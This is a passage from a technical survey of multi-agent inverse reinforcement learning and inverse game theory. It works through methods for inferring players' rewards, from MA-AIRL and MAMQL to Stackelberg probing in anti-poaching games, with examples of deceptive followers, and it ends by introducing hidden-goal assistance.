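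Lin and colleagues write the conditions for joint maximization, coordination equilibria and adversarial equilibria as linear inequalities, and use the Gaussian prior again. They justify this by treating each kind of solution as unique, but ties can produce more than one. If two drivers only want to keep to the same side of the road, both keeping left and both keeping right are coordination equilibria. For the remaining two standards, the observer can check whether the play is an equilibrium but has no simple condition for whether it is the best one. Lin and colleagues therefore look for rewards that make the observed play valuable and leave the players little to gain by cooperating fully for one step.

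Lin and colleagues tested most of these methods on two small grid games in which two agents try to get home without colliding. The agents learned their policies from the true rewards, and the observer knew which standard they followed. For the best Nash equilibrium, the error in the inferred rewards was exactly zero in both games. A single-actor method had errors of 0.27 and 0.28, and a method that assumed Nash play and inferred each player's rewards separately had errors of 0.10. The conditions for a Nash equilibrium usually allow a large set of rewards, so the perfect recovery must depend heavily on the rule for choosing among them. For example, Lin and colleagues recommend a penalty that favours rewards of zero in most states, which fits these games, where the agents earned something only on reaching home. The error measure rescales the inferred rewards to run from 0 to 1, so mistakes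 of scale don't count.

A second soccer experiment showed how much the prior matters. The players were playing a zero-sum game, but the observer assumed only an adversarial equilibrium. One simulated player then used the inferred rewards against an opponent that knew the true ones. The table shows how often the player using the inferred rewards won and lost when the ball changed hands at every collision, rather than at 60% of collisions as in the observed play. The remaining rounds were ties.

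| Prior guess about scoring | Rewards treated as unrelated: won / lost | Relations between rewards known: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0% / 58.0% | 20.5% / 38.2% |
| Medium | 9.4% / 44.0% | 25.1% / 24.8% |
| Strong | 6.8% / 42.5% | 25.0% / 24.8% |

In the right-hand column, the observer knew that a shot's chance of success depends only on the shooter's position, and that all other actions in a state earn the same reward. With this knowledge, even a medium guess led to play as good as that of the opponent who knew the true rewards. Without it, even a nearly correct guess about the goals led to heavy losses. Knowing which rewards must be equal greatly reduces the number of unknowns, which helped more than a better guess at their values.

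Lin and colleagues also report from their earlier work that the numerical error in a reward does not reliably predict how well a player using that reward will do. An error in a state that players never reach does no harm, while a small error near the goal can change the whole plan.

### Learning from samples of play

Few observers know a complete policy, and several robots can have far more than 800 possible combinations of positions. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) introduced MA-AIRL, which infers rewards from recorded play and represents them with neural networks. It needs a simulator of the environment but no list of transition probabilities.

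Their standard of good play is the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium, which allows for noisy choices. In a game with one round, suppose the players take turns reconsidering their actions. Each player $i$ sees the others' current actions $a_{-i}$ and picks action $a_i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i(a_i,a_{-i})}$, where $\lambda$ is the precision. The equilibrium is the distribution over joint actions that this process eventually settles into. With many states, the same process runs at each time step, working backwards from the last, with long-run values in place of rewards.

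The players' actions are correlated because they respond to one another's actual choices, rather than to average behaviour as in a quantal response equilibrium. In the original stag hunt with a precision of 1, a hunter chooses stag 73% of the time if the partner has chosen stag and 12% if the partner has chosen hare. Both hunt stag 22% of the time, compared with about 4% in the quantal response equilibrium.

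This process suits players with a common aim better than opponents. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the sides match, and loses 1 if they differ. Players who chose at the same moment would expect a match half the time. But if player 2 always reconsiders last, the coins differ 88% of the time, so the order of the turns gives player 2 the advantage. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium matches the players' response rules only approximately when those rules don't fit a single joint distribution.

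Ideally, one would infer the rewards that make the recorded joint actions most probable, but the equilibrium is the end point of a long process and has no simple formula. Yu and colleagues therefore use a pseudolikelihood, which multiplies together the probability of each player's action given the others' actions. For two hunters who both hunt stag, this is $0.73\times0.73$, or about 0.53, whereas the true probability that both hunt stag is 0.22. The pseudolikelihoods of the four joint actions don't add up to 1. Still, with enough independent recordings from such an equilibrium, the rewards that maximize the pseudolikelihood approach those that maximize the true likelihood.

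The remaining difficulty is that the calculation involves a sum over every possible course of the game. MA-AIRL replaces it with a contest between two networks for each player. An imitator chooses action $a_i$ with probability $q_i(a_i\mid s)$, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given action came from the expert:

$$D_i(s,\mathbf a)=\frac{e^{f_i(s,\mathbf a)}}{e^{f_i(s,\mathbf a)}+q_i(a_i\mid s)}.$$

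Training adjusts $f_i$ so that the discriminator separates experts from imitators, and adjusts $q_i$ so that the imitator fools it. Once the imitator behaves like the expert, the discriminator's best output is 1/2, so $e^{f_i}=q_i$. The difference in $f_i$ between two actions is then the log ratio of their probabilities, as in the logit formula. An ordinary discriminator would also end at 1/2, but it would have no $f_i$ from which to recover this difference.

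Because $f_i$ reflects the long-run advantage of an action, the method splits it into a reward estimate $g_i$ and a shaping term:

$$f_i=g_i+\gamma h_i(s')-h_i(s).$$

The term $h_i$ is meant to absorb the value of future states and leave the reward in $g_i$. But $g_i$ can depend on actions as well as states, so if the actions fully determine the next state, one can add $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to $g_i$ and subtract $\Phi$ from $h_i$ without changing $f_i$. These versions fit the data equally well, so the split reduces the ambiguity only if training happens to favour the right one. The algorithm also differs from the theory in that each imitator receives only the state, not the other players' current choices.

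Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL on simulated particles that either cooperate to reach landmarks or compete for one. The experts were programs trained on the true rewards, and the observer had 200 episodes of 50 steps each. In a task where three agents had to reach three landmarks, the average score was −43.2 for the experts, −47.5 for MA-AIRL, −52.8 for MA-GAIL, an earlier method that only imitates, and −391.3 for random play. In the competitive task, agents trying to reach the landmark scored −6.79 with MA-AIRL and −6.98 with MA-GAIL, with a reported variation of about 0.3.

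Yu and colleagues also compared the inferred rewards with the true ones. In the competitive task, the linear correlation averaged 0.69 for MA-AIRL and 0.45 for MA-GAIL. At 0.69, a straight-line relation accounts for a little under half the variation in the true reward. Correlation is also unaffected by scale and does not measure agreement in situations outside the sample. The experiments measured imitation and partial recovery of the rewards, but Yu and colleagues did not test transfer by training players on the inferred rewards in a new environment or against new opponents.

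### One player at a time, or all together

Inference in a Markov game doesn't have to use a special equilibrium. In the reduction to single-actor problems by Fu and colleagues, player 1 faces an MDP with the transition probabilities $\bar P$ and the average reward

$$\bar R^1(s,a^1)=\sum_{a^2}\pi^2(a^2\mid s)\,R^1(s,a^1,a^2).$$

If player 1's policy is optimal in this MDP and player 2's is optimal in the corresponding one, the two policies are a Nash equilibrium. This is consistent with the single-actor method's poor results in the soccer experiment. The reduction explains the observed play exactly, but $\bar R^1$ averages over player 2's old behaviour, and the soccer players had to use their rewards against an opponent with a new policy.

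Goktas and colleagues treat all the players together. They describe inference itself as a game between a stabilizer, which chooses the payoff parameters $\theta$, and a destabilizer, which chooses a change of strategy $y_i$ for each player. If $x$ is the observed play, they solve

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{y}\sum_i\big[u_i(y_i,x_{-i};\theta)-u_i(x;\theta)\big].$$

The sum is the players' total regret, which Feik and colleagues also minimize. The destabilizer searches for profitable deviations, and the stabilizer adjusts the payoffs to make them unprofitable. If the minimum is zero, the observed play is a Nash equilibrium under the chosen parameters. The algorithm alternates small steps by the two sides, which avoids computing an equilibrium of the whole game.

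The method must be able to calculate what each player would get under any guess at $\theta$, but it doesn't need the true payoffs. In a Markov game, a simulator does this by playing out possible histories and showing how small changes in the parameters or policies would affect the rewards. The method runs in polynomial time under certain conditions, which all games with finitely many states and actions can meet. Goktas and colleagues list the methods of Fu and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues as having no such guarantee. But the bound for Goktas and colleagues' method grows with $1/\epsilon^{10}$, where $\epsilon$ is the regret the observer is willing to accept, so halving that regret multiplies the bound by 1,024.

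When the observer has only samples of play, Goktas and colleagues look for a simulacrum, which is a set of payoffs together with an equilibrium that reproduces the observations. They add the average squared distance between simulated and real observations to the total regret. This measure can favour unrealistic simulations. Suppose a price is 90 or 110 with equal probability. A simulation that draws from the same distribution, independently of the real price, has an average squared distance of 200, while a simulation with a constant price of 100 has an average squared distance of only 100.

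The experiments with artificial markets tested whether the method could recover buyers' known valuations. The experiments with real data from Spanish electricity markets tested how well it predicted prices, and it did better than ARIMA, a standard forecasting technique. But good price forecasts don't show that the method inferred the companies' true payoffs.

### Drivers and robots in continuous motion

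Drivers and mobile robots choose from a continuous range of actions, so researchers model them as players in a continuous dynamic game. The state contains positions and speeds, and each player steers or accelerates to keep a cost low. The cost is usually a weighted sum of terms such as discomfort, delay and closeness to others, and the observer wants to find the weights.

Suppose two cars travel one behind the other at the same speed and would both like a gap of 10 metres. For one second, the rear car brakes at $b_1$ metres per second squared and the front car accelerates at $b_2$. The gap grows from $g_0$ to $g=g_0+\frac12(b_1+b_2)$. Each driver's cost is

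$$b_i^2+w_i(10-g)^2,$$

where $w_i$ expresses how much the driver cares about the gap compared with a smooth ride. In equilibrium, neither driver can reduce this cost by braking or accelerating slightly more or less, which gives

$$w_i=\frac{2b_i}{10-g}.$$

If the rear car brakes at 2, the front car accelerates at 1 and the gap ends at 8 metres, then $w_1=2$ and $w_2=1$. The observer can now predict what the rear driver would do if the front car kept a constant speed. The gap would start at 6.5 metres, and the rear driver would brake at about 2.3.

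The prediction depends on knowing the gap the drivers want. If they wanted 12 metres, the same behaviour would imply a weight of 1 for the rear driver. Watching the same cars at several different gaps would help separate the desired gap from the weight. Over several seconds, the observer must also decide whether each driver expects the other to react. A rear driver who expects the front car to speed up later may brake gently now, and an observer who overlooks this will think the driver cares little about the gap.

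Noise is a serious problem because sensors often record positions, while the equation needs accelerations. An observer can estimate acceleration from three successive positions, but the calculation magnifies any errors in them. If each position is off by about 10 centimetres and the measurements are half a second apart, the estimated acceleration is off by about 1 metre per second squared. In the example, the rear driver's weight could then be anywhere from 1 to 3, even with the gap known exactly. Measuring every tenth of a second would increase the error to about 24 metres per second squared, which is more than the deceleration any ordinary car can reach by braking.

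Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues take up this problem in *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations* (2021). Instead of computing accelerations from the raw track, an observer can estimate the true motion and the weights together:

$$\min_{w,\,x}\ \sum_t\lVert y_t-x_t\rVert^2\qquad\text{where } x \text{ is an equilibrium path under } w.$$

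Here $y_t$ are the measured positions and $x_t$ the estimated ones. A sudden jump of 10 centimetres in one measurement no longer implies violent braking, because no plausible weights would make a driver brake that way. Assuming equilibrium therefore helps to clean the data as well as explain it. If the drivers aren't in equilibrium, the assumption will distort both the estimated path and the weights.

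### Mixed motives

Drivers at a junction all want to avoid a collision, but each would like to go first. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, designed a method called MAMQL for such mixtures of cooperation and competition. It avoids the contest between networks in MA-AIRL. For each player, it learns an average value for every action,

$$\bar Q_i(s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\,Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}),$$

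and assumes that the player chooses by the logit rule based on these averages. With a precision of 1, the value of a state is $V_i(s)=\log\sum_{a_i}e^{\bar Q_i(s,a_i)}$, which includes a bonus for varied behaviour. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from $\bar Q_i$ leaves the average reward. For example, an action with an average value of 2 that leads to a state worth 1 has an average reward of 1.1 if $\gamma=0.9$.

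A second network then estimates rewards for joint actions that have the right averages, but many different sets of rewards do. With four drivers who can each slow down, speed up or keep going, a state has 81 joint actions, so each driver has 81 unknown rewards and only three averages to constrain them. The form of the network and a penalty term determine which of the possible sets is chosen.

Haynam and colleagues tested the method in three simulated settings. In Gems, two agents collect their own gems for 1 point each, or purple gems for 6 if both stand on one at the same time. In Overcooked, two cooks make onion soup together. In the third setting, four cars cross a junction, gaining 2 points for arriving and losing 4 for a collision. The experts were again trained programs. The table shows average returns, which for Gems are per agent.

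| Method | Gems | Overcooked | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 14.4 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| Copying each agent's actions | 4.5 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| Single-actor inference for each agent | 8.7 | 0 | −1.14 |
| Single-actor method given all agents' actions | 11.5 | 8.5 | 0.31 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.0 | 0.01 | −1.62 |
| MAMQL | 13.1 | 13.2 | 1.71 |

MAMQL nearly matched the experts in two settings and reached just over half their return in Overcooked. MA-AIRL did no better than simple copying in any of these settings, a much weaker result than in the 2019 tests. This doesn't settle how well MA-AIRL works, because the settings were different and the developers of a rival method ran the comparison. Still, the results suggest that MA-AIRL's earlier success with particles doesn't carry over easily to tasks with long sequences of steps.

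Haynam and colleagues also measured the squared error in the inferred rewards, which was 3 to 300 times smaller for MAMQL than for the other methods. They don't compare these errors with the error from guessing zero everywhere. In Overcooked, the experts deliver only one to three soups in 50 steps, so guessing zero would give an average squared error below 5 on the experts' play. A much smaller error than a rival's is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the reward. As with MA-AIRL, the tests covered imitation and reward recovery only in the original setting, without new partners or changed rules. Haynam and colleagues also warn that real people may have biases that the logit rule can't capture.

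### Inferring a reward while playing

The methods so far start from recordings or from policies the observer already knows. Methods that learn from recordings, such as *MA-UITD*, can use only the situations recorded. An observer who takes part in the game can create new situations. In the stag hunt, an observer playing as player 2 can switch to hunting hares and see how player 1 responds.

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer, called the learner, that is also a player in the game. The learner can see the rewards it receives but doesn't know the reward of the other player, the expert, which may partly agree and partly conflict with its own. In one example, a car has to yield to a pedestrian while still getting to its destination.

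Their method, BISIRL, works on two levels. The learner starts with parameters for both players' rewards, computes a policy for each player from the resulting Markov game, and plays its own part against the real expert. At the lower level, it adjusts its estimate of the expert's reward to make the expert's observed actions more probable. At the upper level, it adjusts its own reward parameters to increase what it actually earns and then plays again.

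The learner adjusts its own reward even though it can observe it. Mao and colleagues do this to keep the two players' policies consistent with a single Markov game. But the upper-level objective depends only on the reward the learner actually receives, so the adjusted parameters needn't match the learner's real reward. For example, a car might do best with a policy computed as if braking carried a heavy penalty, because pedestrians then wait for it.

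The upper level is hard to solve because changing the learner's parameters affects both how the learner plays and what it sees, and therefore what it infers about the expert. Calculating the combined effect exactly takes time proportional to the square of the game's length. BISIRL estimates it by changing all the parameters slightly at once in random directions and comparing the results, which takes time proportional to the length. Mao and colleagues prove that the method converges at a rate of $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ rounds of adjustment, so halving the error takes about four times as many rounds.

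The reported performance in four experiments is comparable to that of methods with extra information. The upper level measures success by the reward the learner itself receives, which is a different goal from recovering the expert's reward. For example, a car can avoid a pedestrian without knowing why the pedestrian is crossing. The learner also doesn't choose actions to gather information, so it may never try the action that would reveal the most about the expert if that action seems likely to bring a low reward.

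The inference also assumes that the expert responds well to each new version of the learner's policy. A pedestrian who needs several encounters to notice that a car has become more cautious will keep waiting at the kerb for a while, and the learner would mistake this habit for a preference for waiting.

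## Using inferred payoffs when the other players adapt

People usually infer another player's payoffs to decide what to do next themselves. Payoffs that fit the other player's past play can lead to wrong predictions about how that player will respond to a new situation, as they did with the hare hunter, and acting on them may lead to a bad result.

In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) describe rangers who can patrol only one of two areas at a time and a poacher who chooses one area to attack. If the rangers are in the area the poacher attacks, they gain 1 in area 1 or 0.99 in area 2, and the poacher loses 1. If they are in the other area, they lose 1 and the poacher's gain depends on his type. Type A gains 3 in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2, while type B gains 1 in either area. The poacher knows how the rangers divide their time, but not where they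 will be on a given day.

Suppose the rangers have always spent 40% of their patrols in area 1. Type A expects $0.4\cdot(-1)+0.6\cdot3=1.4$ from attacking area 1 and about $-0.5$ from attacking area 2. Type B expects 0.2 and $-0.2$. Both attack area 1 every time, so the rangers can't tell which type they face, however long they watch. But the best patrols against the two types are different:

| Patrols in area 1 | A attacks | B attacks | Rangers' payoff against A | Rangers' payoff against B |
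|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (observed) | Area 1 | Area 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 50% (best against B) | Area 1 | Area 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% (best against A) | Area 1 | Area 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

(Type B is indifferent at 50% and type A at 75%. The table assumes that they then attack area 1, which the rangers can ensure by patrolling it very slightly less.)

Rangers who mistake A for B get 0 instead of the 0.5 they could have had, and rangers who mistake B for A get $-0.5$, which is worse than before they inferred anything. They could have found out which type they faced by patrolling area 1 for 60% of the time, because A would still attack area 1 and B would switch to area 2.

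### Copying behaviour that works

An alternative to inferring payoffs and acting on them is to copy behaviour that already works. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) shows that even a perfect copy can fail when players are free to depart from it. The paper considers a mediator that recommends actions to a group, such as an app that suggests routes to drivers. The mediator doesn't know what the drivers want, and learns by imitating an expert, such as an earlier version of the app.

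The new app's success can be measured by its value gap or its regret gap. The value gap is the most that any driver loses when everybody follows the new app's recommendations instead of the old one's. The regret gap is the increase, from the old app to the new one, in the most that any one driver could gain by ignoring the recommendations. The two gaps are equal when there is only one driver, but with several drivers the value gap can be zero while the regret gap is large.

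Their proof uses a game of $H$ steps in which two players share a reward. The expert's recommendations lead along a path with no reward. If player 1 disobeys at the start, the players reach a side state that the demonstrations never include. There the expert would recommend actions that leave player 1 unable to reach any reward alone. The copy has no data about this state and recommends a different pair of actions, which lets player 1 disobey again and reach a path with a reward of 1 per step. The copy matches the expert in every state the expert visits, so the value gap is zero under any reward function. But player 1 can gain $H-2$ by disobeying the copy (98 in a game of 100 steps) and nothing by disobeying the expert.

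In this game player 2 would gain just as much, so disobedience is good for everyone. In other games it could hurt the rest of the group.

Inferring rewards from the same demonstrations doesn't remove the difficulty. With a single actor, IRL has an advantage over plain copying because its worst-case loss grows linearly with the number of steps, while the loss from copying grows with the square of that number. Tang and colleagues show that this advantage disappears for the regret gap. If the expert spends at least a fraction $\beta$ of the time in every state, the bounds for both methods contain a factor of $1/\beta$, which is 1,000 if the rarest state takes up 0.1% of the time. If the expert never visits some state that a disobedient player could reach, neither method has any guarantee.

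Tang and colleagues propose two algorithms that avoid this factor. MALICE gives more weight to demonstrations from states that a disobedient player would reach, so the expert must still visit every state at least occasionally. BLADES simulates players disobeying, asks the expert what to recommend in the resulting states, and trains on the answers. Both algorithms go through every possible deviation of every player, and a player with three actions in each of ten states has about 200 trillion possible deviations. They leave practical versions to future work.

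### When the other player responds

Regret holds the other players' behaviour fixed, but the poacher's behaviour changes when the patrols do. The patrol game is a Stackelberg game, in which the leader (here the rangers) commits to a strategy and the follower (the poacher) sees it and responds. The leader commits to probabilities, such as sending 75% of patrols to area 1, and can still keep each day's choice secret.

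Bergerault and colleagues use this setting to ask when inferred payoffs are good enough to act on. Let $\nu^*_\mu(r_2)$ be the response to the leader's policy $\mu$ of a follower with payoffs $r_2$. The leader's expected payoff is

$$J^{\text{leader}}(\mu)=J_1\big(\mu,\nu^*_\mu(r_2)\big).$$

An observer who estimates the follower's payoffs as $\hat r_2$ will choose the policy $\hat\mu$ that would be best if the estimate were correct. The loss from relying on the estimate, which they call Stackelberg sub-optimality, is

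$$\max_\mu J^{\text{leader}}(\mu)-J^{\text{leader}}(\hat\mu),$$

calculated with the true payoffs. Payoffs are strategically identifiable if the observations allow an estimate that makes this loss small. This is less demanding than recovering every payoff. The rangers, for example, only need to know how much they can patrol area 1 before the poacher switches to area 2.

Bergerault and colleagues assume that the follower chooses by the logit rule with a known precision $\eta$. Under this rule, with a precision of 1 and the original 40% of patrols in area 1, type A would attack area 1 with probability 0.87 and type B with probability 0.60, so the rangers could tell them apart without changing their patrols.

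But noise doesn't help in every game. Suppose a leader chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, and gets 1 whenever the follower goes left. One possible follower gains $q-\frac12$ by going left rather than right, where $q$ is the probability of the leader's first action. Another gains $\frac12-q$. Both are indifferent while the leader tosses a coin, so both go left half the time. If the leader switches to always playing the first action and the precision is 2, the first follower goes left 73% of the time and the second 27%. The leader does best by always playing the first action against the first follower and the second action against the second, so any single policy earns at least 0.23 less than the best policy against one of them.

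Bergerault and colleagues prove that a leader can't avoid this problem by choosing a different fixed policy to observe responses to, because a pair of followers like this exists for every fixed policy. Even with unlimited data, no method that sees only the responses to that policy can guarantee a loss below a certain constant with probability above one half. The constant depends only on the precision, and is about 0.13 at a precision of 2.

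In the proof, the follower has a separate unknown payoff for each of the four joint actions, but a fixed leader policy provides only one equation. The rank condition of Liao and colleagues shows that one policy can be enough if a few features determine the payoffs and the follower has many actions.

### Learning by probing

A leader probes the follower by varying its policy to learn from the responses. If the follower never makes mistakes, the leader has to look for the points at which the follower switches. Rangers who knew nothing about the poacher's payoffs could try 50%, then 75% or 25% depending on the response, and so on. Each trial halves the range that contains the switching point, so ten trials locate it to within 0.1 percentage points.

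This becomes much harder with more actions, because an action may be the follower's best response to only a narrow range of leader strategies, and the leader has to find that range. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* reviews methods of this kind by Letchford and colleagues (2009) and Peng and colleagues (2019). The number of observations these methods need grows as a high power of the game's size, and may grow exponentially in the worst case.

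The paper's results show how much easier it is to learn a noisy follower's payoffs. Suppose the leader has $m$ actions and the follower has $n$. Only differences between the follower's payoffs matter, which leaves $m(n-1)$ unknowns, and each leader strategy gives $n-1$ log ratios. If the leader can see the follower's exact probabilities, $m$ linearly independent strategies determine all the differences, however many actions the follower has. Haghtalab and colleagues (2016) had already shown that three strategies are enough in security games, where payoffs have a simpler structure.

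In practice, the leader sees only one action at a time. The number of observations needed to estimate the payoff differences to within $\epsilon$, with a failure probability of $\delta$, is then of order

$$\frac{m\log(mn/\delta)}{\rho\,\epsilon^2},$$

where $\rho$ depends on how noisy the follower is and is about $1/n$ for a typical noisy follower. With ten actions each, an error of 0.1 and a 5% risk, this gives about 76,000 observations, leaving out constants. The advantage fades as the follower becomes more precise and mistakes become rare. The paper cites experiments that put people's precision between 4 and 16 when payoffs range from 0 to 1, including an estimate of 7.6.

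A leader also needs to know more about the payoffs of a noisy follower than about those of a perfect one. In an example from the paper, the follower gets 0.9 from its first action and 1 from its second, whatever the leader does. A perfect follower always takes the second, so the leader earns 0.9 from its own first action and 1.1 from its own second. If the follower takes its inferior action instead, the leader gains 100 from its first action and loses 99 from its second. A follower with a precision of 7.6 takes the inferior action 32% of the time, so the leader can expect about 32 from its first action and $-31$ from its second. The leader therefore has to know how much worse the inferior action is for the follower, and can learn this only from a follower who sometimes takes it.

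### Choosing what to try

Bergerault and colleagues go further by choosing each probe in light of what the leader has learned so far. They describe the follower's payoffs as a weighted sum of $d$ known features, with unknown weights $\omega$. After a warm-up with policies planned in advance, the leader repeats three steps:

1. Find the weights $\hat\omega$ that make the follower's past responses most probable.
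2. Calculate how much each possible policy would reveal about the weights.
3. Play the most informative policy and observe one response.

The second step uses the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity. For policy $\mu$ it is

$$I_\mu(\hat\omega)=\eta^2\,\text{Cov}_b\big[\psi_\mu(b)\big],$$

where $\psi_\mu(b)$ contains the average features of the follower's action $b$ when the leader plays $\mu$, and the covariance is over the actions the follower is expected to take. The algorithm picks the policy that maximizes $\text{Trace}(G^{-1}I_\mu)$, where $G$ is the total information collected so far. A policy scores highly if the follower's response is hard to predict and the follower's options differ in features whose weights are still uncertain. The leader's own payoffs play no part in this choice. The leader may therefore spend time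 learning things that don't affect its current decision, but the knowledge may be useful if its aims change.

With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the leader's loss after $K$ adaptive rounds is at most of order $d/\sqrt K$ times its largest possible payoff. Bergerault and colleagues also prove that in some games with at least 32 features, every method has an average loss of at least $\frac{1}{44}\sqrt{d/K}$ times that payoff. Both bounds fall as $1/\sqrt K$, so no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. The bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt d$. The paper also states an average-case bound without that factor, but derives it from the high-probability bound, which contains the factor.

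The main experiment uses records of elephant movements to simulate an anti-poaching game in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. The park is a grid with 23 accessible locations. The rangers choose probabilities for 23 patrol schedules of ten steps each, and the poachers choose a location by the logit rule, with a precision of about 2.2. The poachers' payoffs depend on three features: the fraction of time the patrol covers a location, the location's value, and the product of the two. The true weights are 0, 1 and $-2/3$, so poachers prefer valuable locations, but less strongly if rangers cover them. The algorithms received up to 1,600 poacher actions, and Bergerault and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs.

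They compared the active method with random probing, a single random policy, and three methods that learn from play at a known equilibrium. For the patrol objective used in training, the active method did about as well as the best of the others, or better. Its advantage over the equilibrium methods was clearer when the rangers used the inferred payoffs for ten new objectives, such as protecting different parts of the park.

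This experiment doesn't test the impossibility result, because there are only three unknown weights and 23 possible responses, so a single patrol policy gives 22 equations, which will usually be enough to determine the weights. That may be why learning from a fixed policy remained competitive. The guarantee for the active method doesn't cover the experiment either. With these values, its formula gives a warm-up of roughly 100,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the experiments used 50 or none.

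The benefit of probing is clearer in an artificial game from the same paper, where only one of the leader's actions affects what the follower gets and the others reveal nothing. The active method quickly found the informative action, and its advantage over random probing grew with the number of uninformative actions.

### The price of a probe

Probing requires control over one of the players. Rangers can change their patrols, but an economist studying two airlines can't make one of them enter a market. The economist has to wait for conditions to change on their own, as they did when two of the drivers stayed at home.

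A probe may also require the leader to accept a lower expected payoff. In the artificial game, the leader's safe actions always yield 0.75. The informative action yields 0.88 on average against the true follower, but would yield only 0.5 against an indifferent one. A leader who expects an indifferent follower and cares only about the next round's payoff will never try the informative action, and so will never discover that this expectation is wrong.

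The rangers in the two-area example give up little by spending a day at 60%. They earn 0.2 against type A and about $-0.2$ against type B, compared with $-0.2$ under the old patrols. From the next day they can use the best patrol for the type they have identified. But in a real park, a badly chosen probe could leave a herd unprotected. The guarantee proved by Bergerault and colleagues applies only to the policy the leader chooses at the end, and does not limit the leader's losses while learning.

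Their model also assumes that the follower responds to each new policy at once. Real poachers may be slow to notice a change, like the pedestrian who keeps waiting for a car that has become more cautious. Each probe would then have to last longer.

### Followers who mislead the leader

A follower who knows that the leader is learning has a reason to act as if its payoffs were different. In Gan and colleagues' example, a poacher of type A who behaves truthfully will face patrols in area 1 75% of the time and expects a payoff of 0. If the poacher behaves like type B until the rangers settle on patrolling area 1 50% of the time, the expected payoff from attacking there is $\frac12\cdot(-1)+\frac12\cdot3=1$.

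Lying lowers the poacher's payoff while the rangers are testing. When they patrol area 1 60% of the time, type A has to attack area 2 to pass for type B, and so gets $-0.2$ instead of 0.6. The poacher loses 0.8 in each round of testing and gains 1 in each round afterwards, so lying in a one-day test leaves the poacher ahead by the next day. In a 100-day test the poacher would lose 80, which makes lying less attractive if poaching will soon end anyway.

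Gan and colleagues show that the rangers can do better by planning for deception and announcing in advance how they will patrol against each type they might identify. Against type A they still choose 75%. Against type B they patrol area 1 very slightly more than 50% of the time, so that a real type B prefers area 2. This lowers their payoff against type B by only 0.005. A type A who pretends to be type B must now attack area 2, as a real type B would, for an expected payoff of about $-1/3$, and does better by being honest. (The paper gives $-1$, which doesn't match its payoff table, but the conclusion is the same.) If the two types are equally likely, the rangers average about 0.25 with this plan, compared with 0 if they believe the lie.

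The plan works only if the poacher must keep behaving like type B. A poacher who could stop imitating type B after the test and attack area 1 would still get about 1, until the rangers noticed and changed their patrols. Finding the best plan is also much harder than finding the best patrol against an honest follower. Gan and colleagues prove that even approximating the best plan to any useful degree is intractable in general. The problem becomes tractable if the leader is allowed to choose at random between strategies for each reported type and considers only plans that make honesty the follower's best choice.

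Type A could imitate only one other type, but in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020), the follower can imitate any payoffs. Their example is equivalent to splitting a dollar. The leader proposes a split, and the follower either accepts it or takes an alternative worth 10 cents, leaving the leader with nothing. A leader who knows the alternative's value offers 10 cents and keeps 90. If the follower always behaves as if the alternative were worth 99 cents, the leader learns to offer 99.

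Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower can always compute, in polynomial time, false payoffs that are optimal for the follower or as close to optimal as it likes. Checking the responses for consistency won't expose the lie, because they fit a possible set of payoffs perfectly. The follower has to know the leader's payoffs to work out which payoffs to imitate.

Deception can do only limited damage because a leader can always choose the strategy with the best worst case. Whatever the deception, a leader who optimizes against the apparent follower expects at least what that strategy guarantees. In the dollar game the guarantee is zero, so it offers no protection. In the two-area patrol game it is also about zero, which is what the rangers get when type A fools them.

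These results show what a calculating follower could gain by responding untruthfully, but they don't measure how often real followers try to do so. Active learning methods are still vulnerable. Gan and colleagues point out that earlier probing methods, including those of Letchford, Haghtalab and Peng and their respective colleagues, assume the follower responds truthfully. The newer algorithm of Bergerault and colleagues makes the same assumption.

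False responses can also help the leader. Gan and colleagues give a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the leader must choose first between cooperating and defecting. An honest follower would defect whatever the leader did, so the leader defects and both get $-2$. If the follower convincingly pretends to prefer mutual cooperation, the leader cooperates, the follower keeps up the pretence by cooperating too, and both get $-1$. (With the false payoffs in the paper, this requires the leader to commit to a single action. A leader who could randomise would cooperate only half the time, and the follower would gain nothing from the lie.)

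## Helping a person whose goal is hidden

A poacher gains by misleading the rangers, but a person usually benefits if an assistant works out their goal in time to help.

### The hidden-goal MDP

Fern and colleagues first described this problem in 2007, and their 2014 paper sets out the full model, the hidden-goal MDP. One of their experiments takes place in a simulated kitchen, where a person cooks one of eight dishes. The parts of the model are:

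- **World states** $S$, which record where the ingredients are, whether the person has mixed or heated them, and which shelf door is open. A distribution $I_S$ gives the probability of each starting state.
- **Goals** $G$, a finite list (here the eight dishes), with a prior probability $I_G(g)$ for each goal.
- **The person's actions** $A$ and policy $\pi(a\mid s,g)$, the probability that a person with goal $g$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The policy doesn't have to be a good one.
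- **The assistant's actions** $A'$, which usually include doing nothing.
- **Transition probabilities** $T$, which say how an action by either of them changes the state.
- **Rewards** $R$, counted from the person's point of view. In the kitchen, every action except pouring costs 1.

Each episode starts with a randomly chosen state and goal. The person and the assistant then take turns until one of them completes the goal or time runs out. The assistant sees the state and everything the person does, and tries to maximize the expected total reward.

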